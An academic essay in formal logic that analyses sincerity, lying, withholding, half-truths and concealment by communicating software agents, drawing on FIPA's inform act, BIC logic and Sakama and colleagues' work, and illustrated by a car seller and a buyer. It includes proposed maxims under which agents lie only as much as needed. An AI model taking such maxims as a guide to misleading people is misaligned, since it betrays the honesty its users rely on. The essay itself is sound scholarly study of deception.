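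In FIPA's logic, an agent that intends to perform an act also intends the act's effect. An inform is therefore an intentional sincere communication in BIC's sense, with a condition on relevance added. The nearly certain seller can't sincerely inform the buyer that the battery is sound, but it can use the operator U to sincerely inform the buyer that it thinks the battery is probably sound, because FIPA's agents are always right about their own attitudes.

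Another principle of the logic is that every agent believes that whoever performs an act has met its lasting preconditions. A buyer who receives an inform about the battery thus concludes that the seller believes the battery is sound. According to FIPA, whether the buyer also comes to believe the battery is sound depends on the buyer's trust in the seller's "sincerity and reliability". But the principle already has the buyer believe that the seller is sincere, so only reliability remains for the buyer to judge. Strictly speaking, a program that sends the word "inform" with a statement it disbelieves has not performed an inform, whether or not anyone else could detect this.

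The inform act came from ARTIMIS, a dialogue system for telephone callers. In *Response to FIPA Call For Proposals*, Sadek, Bretier and Panaget of France Télécom submitted the system's communication language, Arcol, for standardisation. They had built ARTIMIS on a logic similar to Cohen and Levesque's and were demonstrating it on a laboratory version of a directory of voice services. In their first model of inform, the sender had only to believe φ and not believe that the receiver already believed it. They then tightened the second condition so that no two of inform, confirm and disconfirm could apply in the same situation. Sincerity was a natural assumption for this application because there is little to gain from misleading a directory's callers.

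### The objection from negotiation

Sellers and buyers do have something to gain, which is why Singh (1998), the critic Sakama and colleagues quote, ruled Arcol out for negotiation. He makes two objections, one about what messages an agent may send and the other about what it may assume when it receives one.

The objection about sending is weaker than it looks, because an agent can bargain hard without lying, though it cannot bluff. Suppose the seller would accept 4,000 euros for the car but offers it for 4,500. If the offer means that it will sell at 4,500, the offer is sincere. "I can't go below 4,500" would be a lie, and the precondition rules it out. How much a sincere answer reveals also depends on what the buyer asks. In FIPA's example of a call for proposals, an agent asks for *any* price below 10 at which another would sell it plums, and a sincere seller can answer without revealing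 its lowest price. If the agent instead asks for *all* such prices, which the language also allows, a sincere answer would reveal the lowest one, but the seller need not answer. FIPA notes, as a matter for future extension, that negotiators may not fully intend their opening bids.

The objection about receiving messages is more serious because an agent in an open market can't know whether a stranger's program follows the rules. If the agent's logic makes it automatically believe the stranger is sincere, it can't represent its doubts. FIPA acknowledges that an agent might not want to be sincere, for example to protect confidential information, but puts such cases outside the scope of the standard.

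One remedy is to remove the speaker's belief from the definition of the act. In BIC, C_ab φ does not imply B_a φ, so an agent can represent a message as sincere, a lie or bullshit, and can decide for each speaker whether to assume sincerity. The hearer can therefore represent doubt, but it still needs grounds for its decision. Pitt and Mamdani (2000), cited by Sakama and colleagues, also argued for relaxing the sincerity condition.

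Sakama and colleagues propose maxims for agents that are sometimes dishonest. An agent should lie as little as possible to achieve its objective, and should not lie at all if bullshit would achieve it. For example, a salesperson who can sell a product by falsely calling it high-quality should not also call it valuable. They reason that a bigger lie takes the hearer further from reality and is easier to detect. The maxims limit how much an agent lies, but a buyer who knows only that the seller follows them cannot infer from "the battery is sound" that the seller believes it.

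A narrower relaxation concerns the descriptions within a message. Saget and Guyomard (2008), in *Goal-oriented Dialog as a Collaborative Subordinated Activity involving Collective Acceptance*, describe two friends, Tom and Laura, arranging lunch. Laura suggests a restaurant she calls "Chez Dominique". Tom knows that it changed its name while she was away, but he simply agrees. If sincerity required him to believe every description he goes along with, his agreement would count as deception. Saget and Guyomard require only that he *accept* the description for the purpose of getting them both to the same restaurant. For another purpose, such as posting a letter there, he would need the correct address. Their proposal therefore does not excuse a seller who misdescribes the battery, because the buyer wants to know its condition and not just which battery the seller means.

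### What the seller is still free to do

Relaxing the precondition gives a speaker more freedom in what it says, but even the full precondition allows a speaker to say nothing. Its sincerity requirement is that if a informs b that φ, then B_a φ. An agent that sends no messages satisfies this for every φ.

The rest of the standard adds no general requirement to speak. FIPA comments that the sender of an inform has "(somehow)" formed the intention that the receiver should know something, perhaps because the receiver asked. But an agent that asks cannot assume it will get an answer, as in FIPA's example of Harry asking Sally whether it is raining. An agent may also refuse to say whether a statement is true because it does not want the other party to know. The only act that a compliant agent has to implement is "not-understood", which reports that it did not understand something.

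FIPA compares the condition about the hearer's existing views to Grice's maxims of quantity and relation. The condition stops an agent from telling the hearer what it thinks the hearer already knows, but nothing requires the agent to say enough, as Grice's maxim of quantity also does. Sadek and his colleagues wanted ARTIMIS to volunteer relevant information that callers had not explicitly requested, but they submitted protocols for cooperative behaviour separately, so this goal never became part of the definition of informing.

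Now suppose the seller at w3 tells the buyer q, "the car was serviced last month". The seller considers only w3 possible, and q is true there, so the seller believes q and the message is sincere. The seller also aims for the buyer to believe q. At g, the world the seller aims at, the buyer considers only h possible, and q is true at h. If we treat this goal as an intention, the message is an intentional sincere communication.

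The message also meets FIPA's precondition. The seller correctly believes that the buyer is undecided about q. The model does not include probabilities, but a seller that thought the buyer was leaning one way would only have to send a confirm or a disconfirm instead, and would be just as sincere.

The seller wants the buyer to believe p, "the battery is sound", while itself believing ¬p, but this does not change any of the above. In BIC, agents communicate whatever follows logically from their messages, and p follows from q only together with q → p, which the buyer already believes but the seller never states. The seller has not communicated p, so it has neither lied nor bullshitted about the battery. The belief form still counts the seller as insincere about p, because it also covers what the seller wants the buyer to believe.

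## Withholding, concealment and half-truths

When the seller says only that the car was serviced, it does not disclose what it believes about the battery, and it expects the buyer to draw the wrong conclusion. Sakama and colleagues define the first act as withholding information and the second as telling a half-truth. An agent can do either without saying anything it believes to be false.

### Withholding and concealing

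Agent a withholds φ from b if

¬C_ab φ ∧ B_a φ ∧ I_a ¬B_b φ

Agent a withholds φ from agent b if a believes φ, does not communicate it to b, and intends that b not believe it. An agent can withhold one thing while talking about another. For example, a seller that believes the battery is bad withholds this, even while talking at length about the tyres, if it never communicates it to the buyer and intends the buyer not to believe it.

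The last clause is stronger than ¬I_a B_b φ, which would mean only that a does not intend to inform b of φ, as is true of almost everything a knows. But the clause doesn't specify what b should believe instead. An agent that doesn't believe φ may be undecided or may believe ¬φ, so the definition covers both a seller who wants the buyer to be uninformed and one who wants the buyer to be mistaken.

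A seller that has not tested the battery cannot withhold the battery's condition, even if it avoided the test so that it would have nothing to withhold. It can still withhold its own ignorance, because by axiom 5 it believes that it has no view on the condition. The financial consultant who bullshits about stocks also withholds his ignorance if he wants his client to think he believes his own advice.

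The idea comes from the philosopher Thomas Carson, whose 2010 book Sakama and colleagues quote. Carson defines withholding information as failing to offer information that would help someone acquire true beliefs or correct false ones, and concealing information as doing something that hides it. A seller who says nothing about the battery withholds its condition, while a seller who disconnects the battery warning light conceals it. Withholding is not always wrong. If a robber demands to know where the valuables are, a householder who keeps quiet satisfies all three clauses but does nothing immoral.

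### Withholding with an objective

An agent often keeps quiet so that the hearer will believe something else. Sakama and colleagues say that a withholds φ from b with the objective ψ if four conditions hold:

- I_a B_b ψ: a intends b to believe ψ.
- ¬B_a B_b ψ: a does not believe that b already believes ψ.
- B_a(¬B_b φ → B_b ψ): a believes that if b does not believe φ, then b believes ψ.
- a withholds φ from b.

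Suppose the seller doesn't know whether the buyer has phoned the garage. If the buyer has phoned, it knows that the battery is bad; otherwise, it assumes that the battery is sound. The seller keeps quiet, intending the buyer to think that the battery is sound. This meets all four conditions, with ¬p as φ and p as ψ.

Now suppose the seller is sure that the buyer has not phoned. It then believes that the buyer does not believe ¬p. By the third condition and axiom K, it also believes that the buyer believes p, which contradicts the second condition. So an agent can withhold something with an objective only if it thinks the hearer may already know what it is withholding. This excludes the most ordinary case, in which the agent stays quiet so that the hearer will keep a false belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on lying and deception, several philosophers count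 causing someone to *continue* in a false belief as deception. Dropping the second condition would let the definition cover such cases.

### Half-truths

John wants to marry Mary and tells her, truthfully, that he has a permanent position at a company. He expects her to conclude that he will have a stable income. He doesn't mention that the company is almost bankrupt, and he believes that his income will not be stable. Sakama and colleagues use this example to introduce their definition. Agent a tells b the half-truth φ to reach the conclusion ψ if

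C_ab φ ∧ B_a φ ∧ I_a B_b φ ∧ ¬B_a B_b ψ ∧ B_a B_b(φ → ψ) ∧ B_a ¬ψ ∧ ¬C_ab ¬ψ ∧ I_a B_b ψ

Checking this for the seller and the buyer requires a relation for messages in the model. C_ab φ is true at a world if φ is true at every world the relation leads to from there. Let the relation lead from w3 to w1 and w3. At both worlds q, "the car was serviced last month", is true, but p, "the battery is sound", is true only at w1. At w3, the seller therefore communicates q and nothing about p. The seller still aims at g. In the table, φ is q and ψ is p.

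| Clause | Reading | Why it is true at w3 |
|---|---|---|
| C_ab q | The seller communicates that the car was serviced | q is true at w1 and w3 |
| B_a q | The seller believes it | The seller considers only w3 possible, and q is true there |
| I_a B_b q | The seller intends the buyer to believe it | At g the buyer considers only h possible, and q is true there |
| ¬B_a B_b p | The seller does not think the buyer already believes the battery is sound | At w3 the buyer considers w4 possible, where p is false |
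| B_a B_b(q → p) | The seller thinks the buyer takes a service to mean a sound battery | The conditional is true at w1, w2 and w4 |
| B_a ¬p | The seller believes the battery is bad | p is false at w3 |
| ¬C_ab ¬p | The seller does not communicate that it is bad | p is true at w1 |
| I_a B_b p | The seller intends the buyer to believe it is sound | p is true at h |

The clauses also imply that a half-truth must be new to the buyer, as far as the seller knows. The seller thinks the buyer believes q → p, so if it thought the buyer already believed q, it would have to think the buyer already believed p, which the fourth clause rules out. In BIC, a seller can't mislead the buyer by reminding it of something, because every agent has already drawn all the consequences of its beliefs. For the same reason, no tautology can be a half-truth, although Sakama and colleagues state that one can.

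They also say that a half-truth may stop working when the speaker adds a second true statement. This certainly happens with people. If the seller adds that the service didn't include the battery, a human buyer will probably stop relying on the rule of thumb. But the definition does not capture this. A buyer who believes q → p also believes (q ∧ r) → p for any r, so the longer message meets every clause the shorter one met, provided the seller believes r, intends the buyer to believe it, and still does not communicate ¬p. To express how extra information can undo an inference, the logic would need a conditional that allows exceptions.

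Some true statements mislead without being half-truths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a joke in which Pavel truthfully tells the distrustful Trofim that he is going to Pinsk, expecting Trofim to conclude that he is going to Minsk. Pavel doesn't want Trofim to believe his statement, so it doesn't meet the third clause of the definition of a half-truth. He hasn't withheld his destination either, since he has stated it. This double bluff is also neither a lie nor bullshit, so it falls outside all four of Sakama and colleagues' categories of dishonesty.

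### Lies and half-truths as forms of withholding

An agent who lies that φ also withholds ¬φ. By definition, the lie gives C_ab φ, B_a ¬φ and I_a B_b φ. The three clauses of withholding ¬φ follow:

1. a believes ¬φ. This is part of the lie.
2. a does not communicate ¬φ, because it communicates φ and, by axiom D for communication, no agent communicates both.
3. a intends that b not believe ¬φ. By axiom D for belief, an agent that believes φ does not believe ¬φ. Since a intends b to believe φ, and intentions are closed under logical consequence, a also intends b not to believe ¬φ.

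An agent a who tells b a half-truth φ to make b believe ψ also withholds ¬ψ from b. The definition of a half-truth includes B_a ¬ψ, ¬C_ab ¬ψ and I_a B_b ψ, and I_a ¬B_b ¬ψ follows from the last of these as in step 3. At w3, the seller therefore withholds the fact that the battery is bad.

Both proofs use the same three facts: a believes a statement is false, intends b to believe it, and does not tell b that it is false. Any agent that meets these conditions withholds the correction, no matter how it tries to produce the false belief.

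In one of their maxims, Sakama and colleagues advise agents never to withhold information if a half-truth would achieve the same objective. This is hard to take literally, because an agent who tells a half-truth also withholds something. Their formula avoids the contradiction by comparing two uses of a single statement, withholding it and telling it as a half-truth.

### The two accounts of sincerity

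Every half-truth satisfies message sincerity, since C_ab φ and B_a φ are its first two clauses.

The belief form of goal sincerity, G_a B_b φ → B_a φ, gives the opposite result if we treat the speaker's intentions as goals. A speaker who tells a half-truth believes ¬ψ but wants the hearer to believe ψ. By axiom D, the speaker does not believe ψ, and so is insincere about ψ. Pavel's double bluff is insincere for the same reason, because he wants Trofim to believe that he is not going to Pinsk, though he believes that he is.

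The 1985 form, G_a B_b φ → G_a φ, is slightly more lenient, as in the example of the hopeful seller. John expects his company to fail but may hope for a rescue. If he aims only at worlds where the rescue happens, he is sincere in the 1985 sense even though he tells Mary a half-truth. Cohen and Levesque's later theory rules this out.

Before applying the belief form to silence, we restrict φ to statements about the car. An honest seller who tells the buyer q wants the buyer to believe q and therefore, by axiom 4, to believe that the buyer believes q. But before speaking, the seller does not think the buyer believes q. So if φ could be "the buyer believes q", every speaker with news to tell would be insincere.

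If the seller says nothing, it can still aim at g, where the buyer thinks the battery is sound. It may expect the buyer to assume that a seller would have mentioned a fault. A silent seller with this aim is insincere about p for the same reason as the seller that tells the half-truth.

If we change the seller's goal world from g to w3, the actual world, the seller wants to leave the buyer's beliefs as they are. The buyer believes neither p nor ¬p in w3, so the seller no longer wants it to believe anything false about the battery's condition and is sincere about both propositions. But the seller believes ¬p, does not communicate it, and intends the buyer not to believe it, so it still withholds the fact that the battery is bad.

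| What the seller says | World it aims at | Withholds ¬p? | Message sincerity | Belief form, for p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The battery is sound" | g | yes | fails | fails |
| "The car was serviced last month" | g | yes | passes | fails |
| Nothing | g | yes | passes, as there is no message | fails |
| Nothing | w3 | yes | passes, as there is no message | passes |

Sakama and colleagues prove that withholding is not sincere communication, but only in the sense that an agent cannot sincerely communicate φ without communicating φ. This holds for anything an agent leaves unsaid, even innocently, so the theorem does not conflict with the last two rows.

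In the last row, the buyer still believes q → p at w3, which the seller believes to be false. Because the seller aims at w3, it has the goal that the buyer believe this, so it is insincere about q → p. That seems right for a seller who relies on the buyer's mistaken rule but harsh for one who merely tolerates it, and the goal operator does not distinguish the two. This problem does not arise if the buyer has no such rule.

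The belief form separates ignorance from error. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, not knowing the capital of Estonia differs from thinking that it is Riga. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan nevertheless count preventing someone from acquiring a true belief as "negative deception". An example would be hiding part of a newspaper so that someone won't read about an earthquake. The encyclopedia entry raises the objection that this only keeps the person ignorant. A ban on concealment would follow Chisholm and Feehan's view.

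Sakama and colleagues treat all withholding as attempted deception, which succeeds if withholding φ causes the hearer to believe ¬φ. A seller who wants the buyer to stay undecided, and succeeds, would therefore count as a failed deceiver. They also rank half-truths above withholding, because a half-truth at least communicates something the speaker believes. For a seller who aims only at ignorance, the belief form reverses this ranking, and the buyer has reason to prefer the reversed order. A buyer who hears the half-truth thinks the battery is sound and sees no need to test it, whereas one who is told nothing is still undecided and may well ask.

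### Forgetting, postponing and hiding

One of BIC's axioms makes it a poor description of many ordinary omissions:

¬C_ab φ → I_a ¬C_ab φ

In BIC, if an agent does not communicate something, it intends not to communicate it. A seller who forgets to mention the spare wheel therefore counts as intending not to mention it. This does not by itself make the seller guilty of withholding, which also requires intending the buyer to remain unaware of the wheel. But BIC cannot represent the fact that the seller forgot.

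A BIC agent also cannot postpone a message. Suppose the seller is silent about the battery for now but intends to disclose the fault before the buyer signs, so that I_a C_ab ¬p. Because the seller is silent, the axiom implies that it also intends not to disclose the fault, I_a ¬C_ab ¬p, and under axiom D it cannot have both intentions. Sakama and colleagues say they mean intentions to act now, which makes this result less strange. A dialogue agent that plans several messages ahead would still need a logic that represents time.

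Neither theorem about withholding depends on this axiom, so it could be dropped. The definition of withholding would then need the extra clause I_a ¬C_ab φ to exclude forgetful agents. The theorem about lies would still hold, because a liar intends to communicate φ and so intends not to communicate ¬φ. The theorem about half-truths would not hold unless the definition of a half-truth gained a similar clause, because the current definition requires only that the speaker does not communicate ¬ψ.

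Concealment is harder to add because communication is the only kind of act in the BIC logic. A seller who disconnects the warning light therefore satisfies the same formula as one who just keeps quiet. *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* describes an operator E_a φ, "a brings it about that φ", which means that a is the decisive factor in φ's being true. We might then define concealing φ from b as B_a φ ∧ E_a ¬B_b φ. This definition would exclude failed attempts, though, such as when the buyer notices the disconnected light. A related operator, which Sakama and colleagues mention in discussing work on fraud, covers attempts that may fail.

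Even that operator would distinguish concealing from withholding only if silence did not count as an attempt to keep the buyer uninformed. The practical difference is that the buyer can still check the warning light if the seller stays silent, but not if the seller has disconnected it.

### Expectations and obligations

BIC also has no operator for expectation, promise or obligation, as Sakama and colleagues acknowledge. Carson thinks these determine when withholding is deception. A review of his 2010 book *Lying and Deception* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews discusses his example of a tax adviser who knows of an exemption that would save her client a lot of money but does not mention it. According to Carson, she deceives the client, because he can expect her to tell him and her silence makes him believe he cannot save any more. The reviewer agrees that she deceives him if she intentionally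 causes this belief, but doubts that the client's expectation is enough to show that she intends to.

In Cohen and Levesque's system, whether the adviser's silence is insincere depends on what she foresees. If she aims to keep quiet and is certain that, whatever happens, her silence will leave the client with the false belief, then his holding that belief is one of her goals, and she is insincere. The client's expectation matters because it lets her predict his inference. An adviser who doesn't think about what he will infer may be negligent, but she still counts as sincere. In BIC, no axiom turns a foreseen consequence into an intended one, so the reviewer's doubt stands.

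Obligations can also apply where nobody aims at a false belief. Carson (2001), in *Deception and Withholding Information in Sales*, argues that salespeople have a prima facie duty (one that other considerations can outweigh) to warn customers of potential hazards, which he lists separately from their duty not to lie or deceive. Suppose one seller doesn't mention that a battery is slow to start the car, and another doesn't mention that a battery may catch fire. Both may want the buyer only to remain undecided. Both satisfy the same formula for withholding and pass the belief form, but only the second has failed to warn the buyer of a hazard.

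## When an agent may stay silent

A seller that believes the battery is bad, says nothing, and wants the buyer to remain undecided passes both message sincerity and the belief form of goal sincerity. It would fail two stronger conditions. In both, R_ab φ means "φ is relevant to b, as far as a can tell":

- Ban on concealment: (B_a φ ∧ R_ab φ) → ¬G_a ¬B_b φ
- Duty to disclose: (B_a φ ∧ R_ab φ) → G_a B_b φ

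If a speaker believes a relevant fact, the ban forbids the speaker from aiming for the hearer to be ignorant of that fact, while the duty requires the speaker to aim for the hearer to believe it.

Both formulas were constructed for this comparison, though published work comes close to each. Galliers calls an act concealing if the speaker believes φ and expects that, after the act, no hearer will believe that the speaker believes it. Silence can be such an act. On her definition, the speaker hides its own belief, so a seller could conceal its belief while the buyer learns about the battery from a mechanic. Her definition also classifies acts without forbidding any. *A logic of intention with cooperation principles and with assertive speech acts* comes closest to the duty. Its principles of cooperation let an agent derive new intentions from its beliefs about what others intend. If b intends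 to find out whether φ, such a principle could lead agent a to intend that b find out.

The duty implies the ban as long as a's goals are consistent. Suppose a believes a relevant φ. The duty then requires G_a B_b φ. If a also had the goal ¬B_b φ, its goals would be inconsistent, which axiom D for goals excludes. So ¬G_a ¬B_b φ holds, as the ban requires.

A model with four worlds shows that the converse fails. The seller knows the state of the battery in all of them.

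| World | Battery | Buyer |
|---|---|---|
| u1 (actual) | bad | undecided: considers u1 and u2 possible |
| u2 | sound | undecided: considers u1 and u2 possible |
| u3 | bad | believes it is bad |
| u4 | sound | believes it is sound |

If the seller aims only at u3, it satisfies both conditions, and if it aims only at u1, it breaks both. A seller that doesn't mind whether the buyer finds out aims at u1 and u3 together. It satisfies the ban because the buyer knows at u3, so the seller does not have the goal that the buyer remain ignorant. But it breaks the duty because the buyer is undecided at u1, so the seller does not have the goal that the buyer know either.

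Neither condition replaces goal sincerity. The ban covers a seller that believes the battery is bad and wants the buyer to think it is sound, because this seller also wants the buyer not to believe the truth. But the ban does not cover a seller that vouches for a battery it has not checked, or one that lies about something irrelevant. The belief form covers both. Together, the belief form and the duty imply that, for any relevant φ, the speaker wants the hearer to believe φ exactly when it believes φ itself.

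### What makes a fact relevant

Nested operators give one definition of relevance:

R_ab φ = B_a G_b(B_b φ ∨ B_b ¬φ)

Agent a believes that b's goal is to have a view on whether φ is true. The buyer in the small model has such a goal if it aims at u3 and u4. In each of these worlds it believes either that the battery is bad or that it is sound, but it does not have the goal of holding one belief in particular.

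The broad meaning of "goal" is a problem here too, because it makes too many matters relevant. If a buyer is certain it will always think the battery is sound, it regards having this opinion as inevitable. Having the opinion is therefore one of its goals, and the battery counts as relevant. This is the desired result for the battery, but the same reasoning makes every matter on which the buyer has a fixed opinion relevant, including the capital of Estonia. Replacing G_b with an intention operator creates the opposite problem. A buyer that thinks it already knows about the battery need not intend to find out, so its mistake may not count as relevant.

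Defining relevance by the hearer's other goals, instead of by what it wants to know, would make too many facts relevant. On this definition, a fact φ is relevant if, for some ψ, a believes that b has the goal ψ and that φ would defeat it: B_a G_b ψ ∧ B_a □(φ → ¬ψ). Suppose the buyer wants to drive to work on Monday. The definition covers the overconfident buyer, who needs to hear about the bad battery even if it never wonders about the battery. But if a bad battery defeats the plan, so does the combined fact that the battery is bad and the seller's aunt lives in Lyon. The seller would then have to aim at the buyer's believing both halves, and so tell it about the aunt. Restricting relevance to the weakest fact that defeats the plan doesn't help, because that fact is merely that the buyer won't get to work. The definition in terms of what b wants to know avoids this problem, since a buyer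 can want to know about the battery without wanting to know whether the combined fact holds.

The narrowest test of whether an agent must speak is whether it has been asked an explicit question. *A logic of intention with cooperation principles* derives the effects of asking "Does A hold?" from those of stating "I have the intention to know whether A". In the notation used here, the buyer's question is C_ba I_b(B_b φ ∨ B_b ¬φ). If the seller takes the question as sincere, it comes to believe that the buyer intends to find out whether φ holds. A question also leaves a record that a third party can check. But a buyer can't ask about a fault it hasn't thought of.

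### Why the duty cannot cover everything

Without the relevance condition, the seller would have to try to make the buyer believe everything the seller believes. Beliefs are closed under logical consequence, so the seller has infinitely many. For example, a seller that believes the battery is bad also believes that the battery is bad or it is raining in Lima, and any other statement could replace the one about Lima. An ideal hearer would draw all these conclusions unaided, but a person or a program with limited time would not, and the seller would never finish stating them.

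The unrestricted duty is also impossible to satisfy, even for ideal agents, whenever the speaker thinks it has something to disclose:

1. Suppose a believes φ and believes that b does not: B_a(φ ∧ ¬B_b φ).
2. By the unrestricted duty, a must aim at b's believing this whole sentence: G_a B_b(φ ∧ ¬B_b φ).
3. But for b this is a Moore sentence, which b cannot believe.
4. So a would be aiming at an impossibility, which axiom D for goals forbids.

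Relevance alone does not prevent this. If b aims to have a view on φ, then in every world it aims at, b believes that "φ, and b does not believe φ" is false. So b also aims to have a view on that sentence, which makes it relevant. The ban fails for the same reason. Since b cannot believe the sentence, b's not believing it is trivially among a's goals. Excluding statements about the hearer's own current beliefs fixes both conditions. The seller still has to disclose the fault, but does not have to tell the buyer that the buyer is unaware of it.

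### Ignorance that the speaker cannot prevent

Suppose a garage tells the seller after the sale that the battery is bad. The buyer has moved abroad without leaving an address, and the seller is certain that the buyer will never find out, whatever happens. For Cohen and Levesque, an agent's goals include anything it believes is inevitable, so the buyer's ignorance is one of the seller's goals. The seller therefore breaks the ban on having that goal, even though it would gladly pass on the news. It also breaks the duty to make informing the buyer a goal, because it cannot have a goal it thinks is impossible.

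Intention is a better operator for the ban, because in BIC an agent does not automatically intend what it foresees:

(B_a φ ∧ R_ab φ) → ¬I_a ¬B_b φ

This forbids withholding a relevant fact, since withholding includes intending that the hearer not believe it. If Trofim wants to know where Pavel is going, it also forbids Pavel's double bluff, in which Pavel states his destination but intends Trofim not to believe it.

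Basing the ban on persistent goals would also exclude what the agent merely accepts, but it could miss a seller that hides a fault. Such a seller usually believes that the buyer is already unaware of the fault, and in Cohen and Levesque's later theory an agent cannot have a persistent goal that it thinks it has achieved. The ban must therefore mention a later event, such as the buyer signing the contract without knowing about the fault.

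The duty must exempt speakers that think the hearer cannot learn φ. Outside this exemption, the duty still implies the ban when both are stated with the intention operator, because intentions in BIC are also consistent.

### Five cases

In each case below, the agent believes some fact and says nothing about it, but doesn't want the hearer to believe anything false. The table shows whether each condition allows the silence. Relevance is defined by what the hearer wants to know, and the ban is stated in terms of intention.

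| Case | Message sincerity | Goal sincerity | Ban on concealment | Duty to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer asks whether the battery is bad | allowed | allowed | allowed only if the seller does not intend the buyer's ignorance | forbidden |
| The buyer wants to know but does not ask | allowed | allowed | allowed only if the seller does not intend the buyer's ignorance | forbidden |
| The seller's aunt lives in Lyon, which does not interest the buyer | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |
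| The buyer wonders why the previous owner sold the car; he told the seller in confidence that he is ill | allowed | allowed | allowed only if the seller does not intend the buyer's ignorance | forbidden |
| A robber asks a householder where the valuables are | allowed | allowed | allowed only if the householder does not intend the robber's ignorance | forbidden |

Neither form of sincerity requires the agent to speak. The ban and the duty sometimes do, but they apply equally to the robber and the buyer. Under the ban, a householder could keep quiet only if they didn't care whether the robber found the jewels. Someone who keeps a secret usually intends that others not learn it, so the ban also rules out keeping most secrets.

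Changing the test of relevance does not help. If only explicit questions counted, the seller could stay silent towards a buyer that did not ask, but the householder would still have to answer the robber. Considering the listener's other goals does not separate the two cases either, because the robber, like the buyer, has goals that depend on the answer. The difference is that the householder owes the robber nothing.

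### What the speaker owes the hearer

Sakama and colleagues quote Carson's test for when withholding is immoral: there must be "a clear expectation, promise, and/or professional obligation" that the speaker will provide the information. We can sketch this with an operator O φ, "it ought to be the case that φ", replacing relevance with an obligation:

- Ban: (B_a φ ∧ O B_b φ) → ¬I_a ¬B_b φ
- Duty: (B_a φ ∧ O B_b φ) → I_a B_b φ

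The householder is now free to keep quiet, because nothing requires that the robber know where the valuables are. The seller must disclose that the battery is dangerous if, as Carson holds, salespeople have a duty to warn of hazards.

The obligation should concern belief, not knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Paradox of Epistemic Obligation (Åqvist 1967)* gives the example of a guard who ought to know that his bank is being robbed. Knowing something implies that it is true, and in standard deontic logic, the usual logic of obligation, whatever an obligatory state implies is also obligatory, so it follows that the bank ought to be robbed. Likewise, if the buyer ought to know that the battery is bad, the battery ought to be bad. Belief does not imply truth, so O B_b φ does not imply that φ ought to be true.

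Of the three grounds in Carson's test, expectation can be partly formalised without an obligation operator. If the buyer expects the seller to mention a fault φ, then B_b(B_a φ → C_ab φ). When the buyer notices that the seller has not mentioned one, axiom K gives B_b ¬B_a φ, so the buyer believes the seller knows of no fault. If the buyer also thinks that the seller would know, B_b(φ → B_a φ), it concludes that there is no fault. A seller that stays silent to produce this conclusion already breaks the belief form. Promises and professional duties can require disclosure even where silence misleads nobody. A client who has learned to expect little from a tax adviser draws no conclusion from her silence, but she still owes him the information.

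The formula for expectation expresses only a prediction, and a robber with a gun may confidently predict that he will get an answer. Carson's test works only if "expectation" means something the hearer is entitled to, and formalizing that requires the obligation operator again.

Obligations also depend on what the speaker knows. In *The Logic of Knowledge Based Obligation*, Pacuit, Parikh and Cogan point out that nobody can expect a doctor to treat a patient she doesn't know is ill. The patient, or someone else, therefore has a secondary obligation to inform her. Similarly, a seller may have no reason to mention that a battery is weak in extreme cold until the buyer mentions moving to northern Norway.

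In the case of the previous owner's illness, the seller may have two obligations. The seller promised him that the buyer would not learn of it, O ¬B_b φ, but the buyer might be entitled to know why he sold the car, O B_b φ. Standard deontic logic cannot describe this conflict because its own version of axiom D makes the two obligations inconsistent. *How Knowledge Triggers Obligation* (2021) extends a logic of knowledge-based obligations to distinguish prima facie obligations from all-things-considered ones. Both of the seller's obligations could then be prima facie, with the promise prevailing all things considered. But a logic of this kind needs some ranking of the obligations to determine which prevails.

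### Silence under three moral theories

In *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts*, Icard, Bourgne and colleagues (2026) compare such rankings in a program that evaluates what an agent says according to several moral theories. In their example, from Sartre's story *The Wall*, Falangists interrogate Pablo about where his comrade Ramon is hiding. Pablo believes that Ramon is with his family, but Ramon is in a cemetery. If Pablo says "Madrid", he lies and the statement is false. If he says "the cemetery", he also lies, but the statement happens to be true and Ramon dies. Pablo can also stay silent, but he may be harmed for refusing to answer.

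Icard and colleagues' deontological theory, modelled on Kant, has two absolute maxims: do not enable a killing, and do not assert what you do not believe. When they assume that Pablo cannot stay silent, the theory forbids everything he can say, because an honest answer would enable a murder and a dishonest one would break the second maxim. If he can stay silent, he can obey both maxims, because he asserts nothing and gives no information that would help anyone kill Ramon.

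Benjamin Constant, who argued with Kant about lying, held that we owe the truth only to those who have a right to it. The program's version of this view permits both of Pablo's lies, since murderers have no such right. A second version permits a lie if honesty would have had worse consequences. Utilitarianism applied to Pablo's expectations forbids silence and permits only saying "Madrid" and then escaping, because he believes that only this plan harms nobody. If it is applied to the actual consequences instead, he may say "Madrid" but not "the cemetery".

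Constant's condition on who has a right to the truth could also be used in the ban or the duty. But if the speaker may stay silent, Kant's rule already protects Ramon without permitting a lie.

The program cannot express the ban because Icard and colleagues evaluate only one speaker and leave out nested beliefs, so they have no formula for wanting the hearer not to know. An agent that withholds a secret and one that has nothing to say perform the same act of silence. The program also assumes that if the speaker does not believe something, the speaker believes it is false, so it cannot represent the seller that has not checked the battery.

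### Openness as part of sincerity or as a separate virtue

Without openness, a speaker can satisfy a definition of sincerity by keeping quiet, which is one reason to include it. If a seller doesn't mention a fire hazard and the buyer signs without knowing about it, the seller's sincerity may not have helped the buyer. Grice's maxims offer some further support, since he derives truthfulness and informativeness from the same principle of cooperation. Sakama and colleagues note that lies break his first maxim of quality, whereas withholding information and telling half-truths both break his first maxim of quantity. If half-truths are insincere, as most people would say, then breaking a maxim of quantity can be insincere.

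This last argument is weaker than it looks. The belief form already counts half-truths as insincere, without any rule about how much to say, because the speaker wants to produce a false belief. A seller that merely wants the buyer to remain undecided is not trying to produce one.

There are also good reasons to keep openness separate from sincerity. Whether a speaker satisfies the belief form depends only on its own beliefs and goals, while the ban depends on what it thinks the hearer wants or what it owes the hearer. Under the ban, the same silence could therefore become insincere when the buyer develops an interest in batteries. Sincerity and openness also support different inferences. A hearer can infer what a sincere speaker believes from its message, but can infer from silence that the speaker has nothing to report only if the speaker is cooperative, meaning that it tells whatever it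 believes on the matter. If a lawyer volunteers only what favours her client, the hearer may be able to make the first inference but not the second.

Galliers also separates truthfulness from openness, treating them as independent properties of an act. Her agents are autonomous, in that they control which beliefs they adopt and reveal in a dialogue. She quotes Jeffrey Rosenschein's example of an automated secretary that must protect its employer's private interests while scheduling a meeting with another secretary. A truthful statement can reveal the speaker's belief or conceal it. An untruthful statement that conceals the speaker's belief is a lie meant to stay undiscovered, and one that reveals it is irony. Hearers assume that a speaker is both truthful and open unless they have reason to think otherwise, so a speaker that conceals something benefits from their false assumption that it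 is open.

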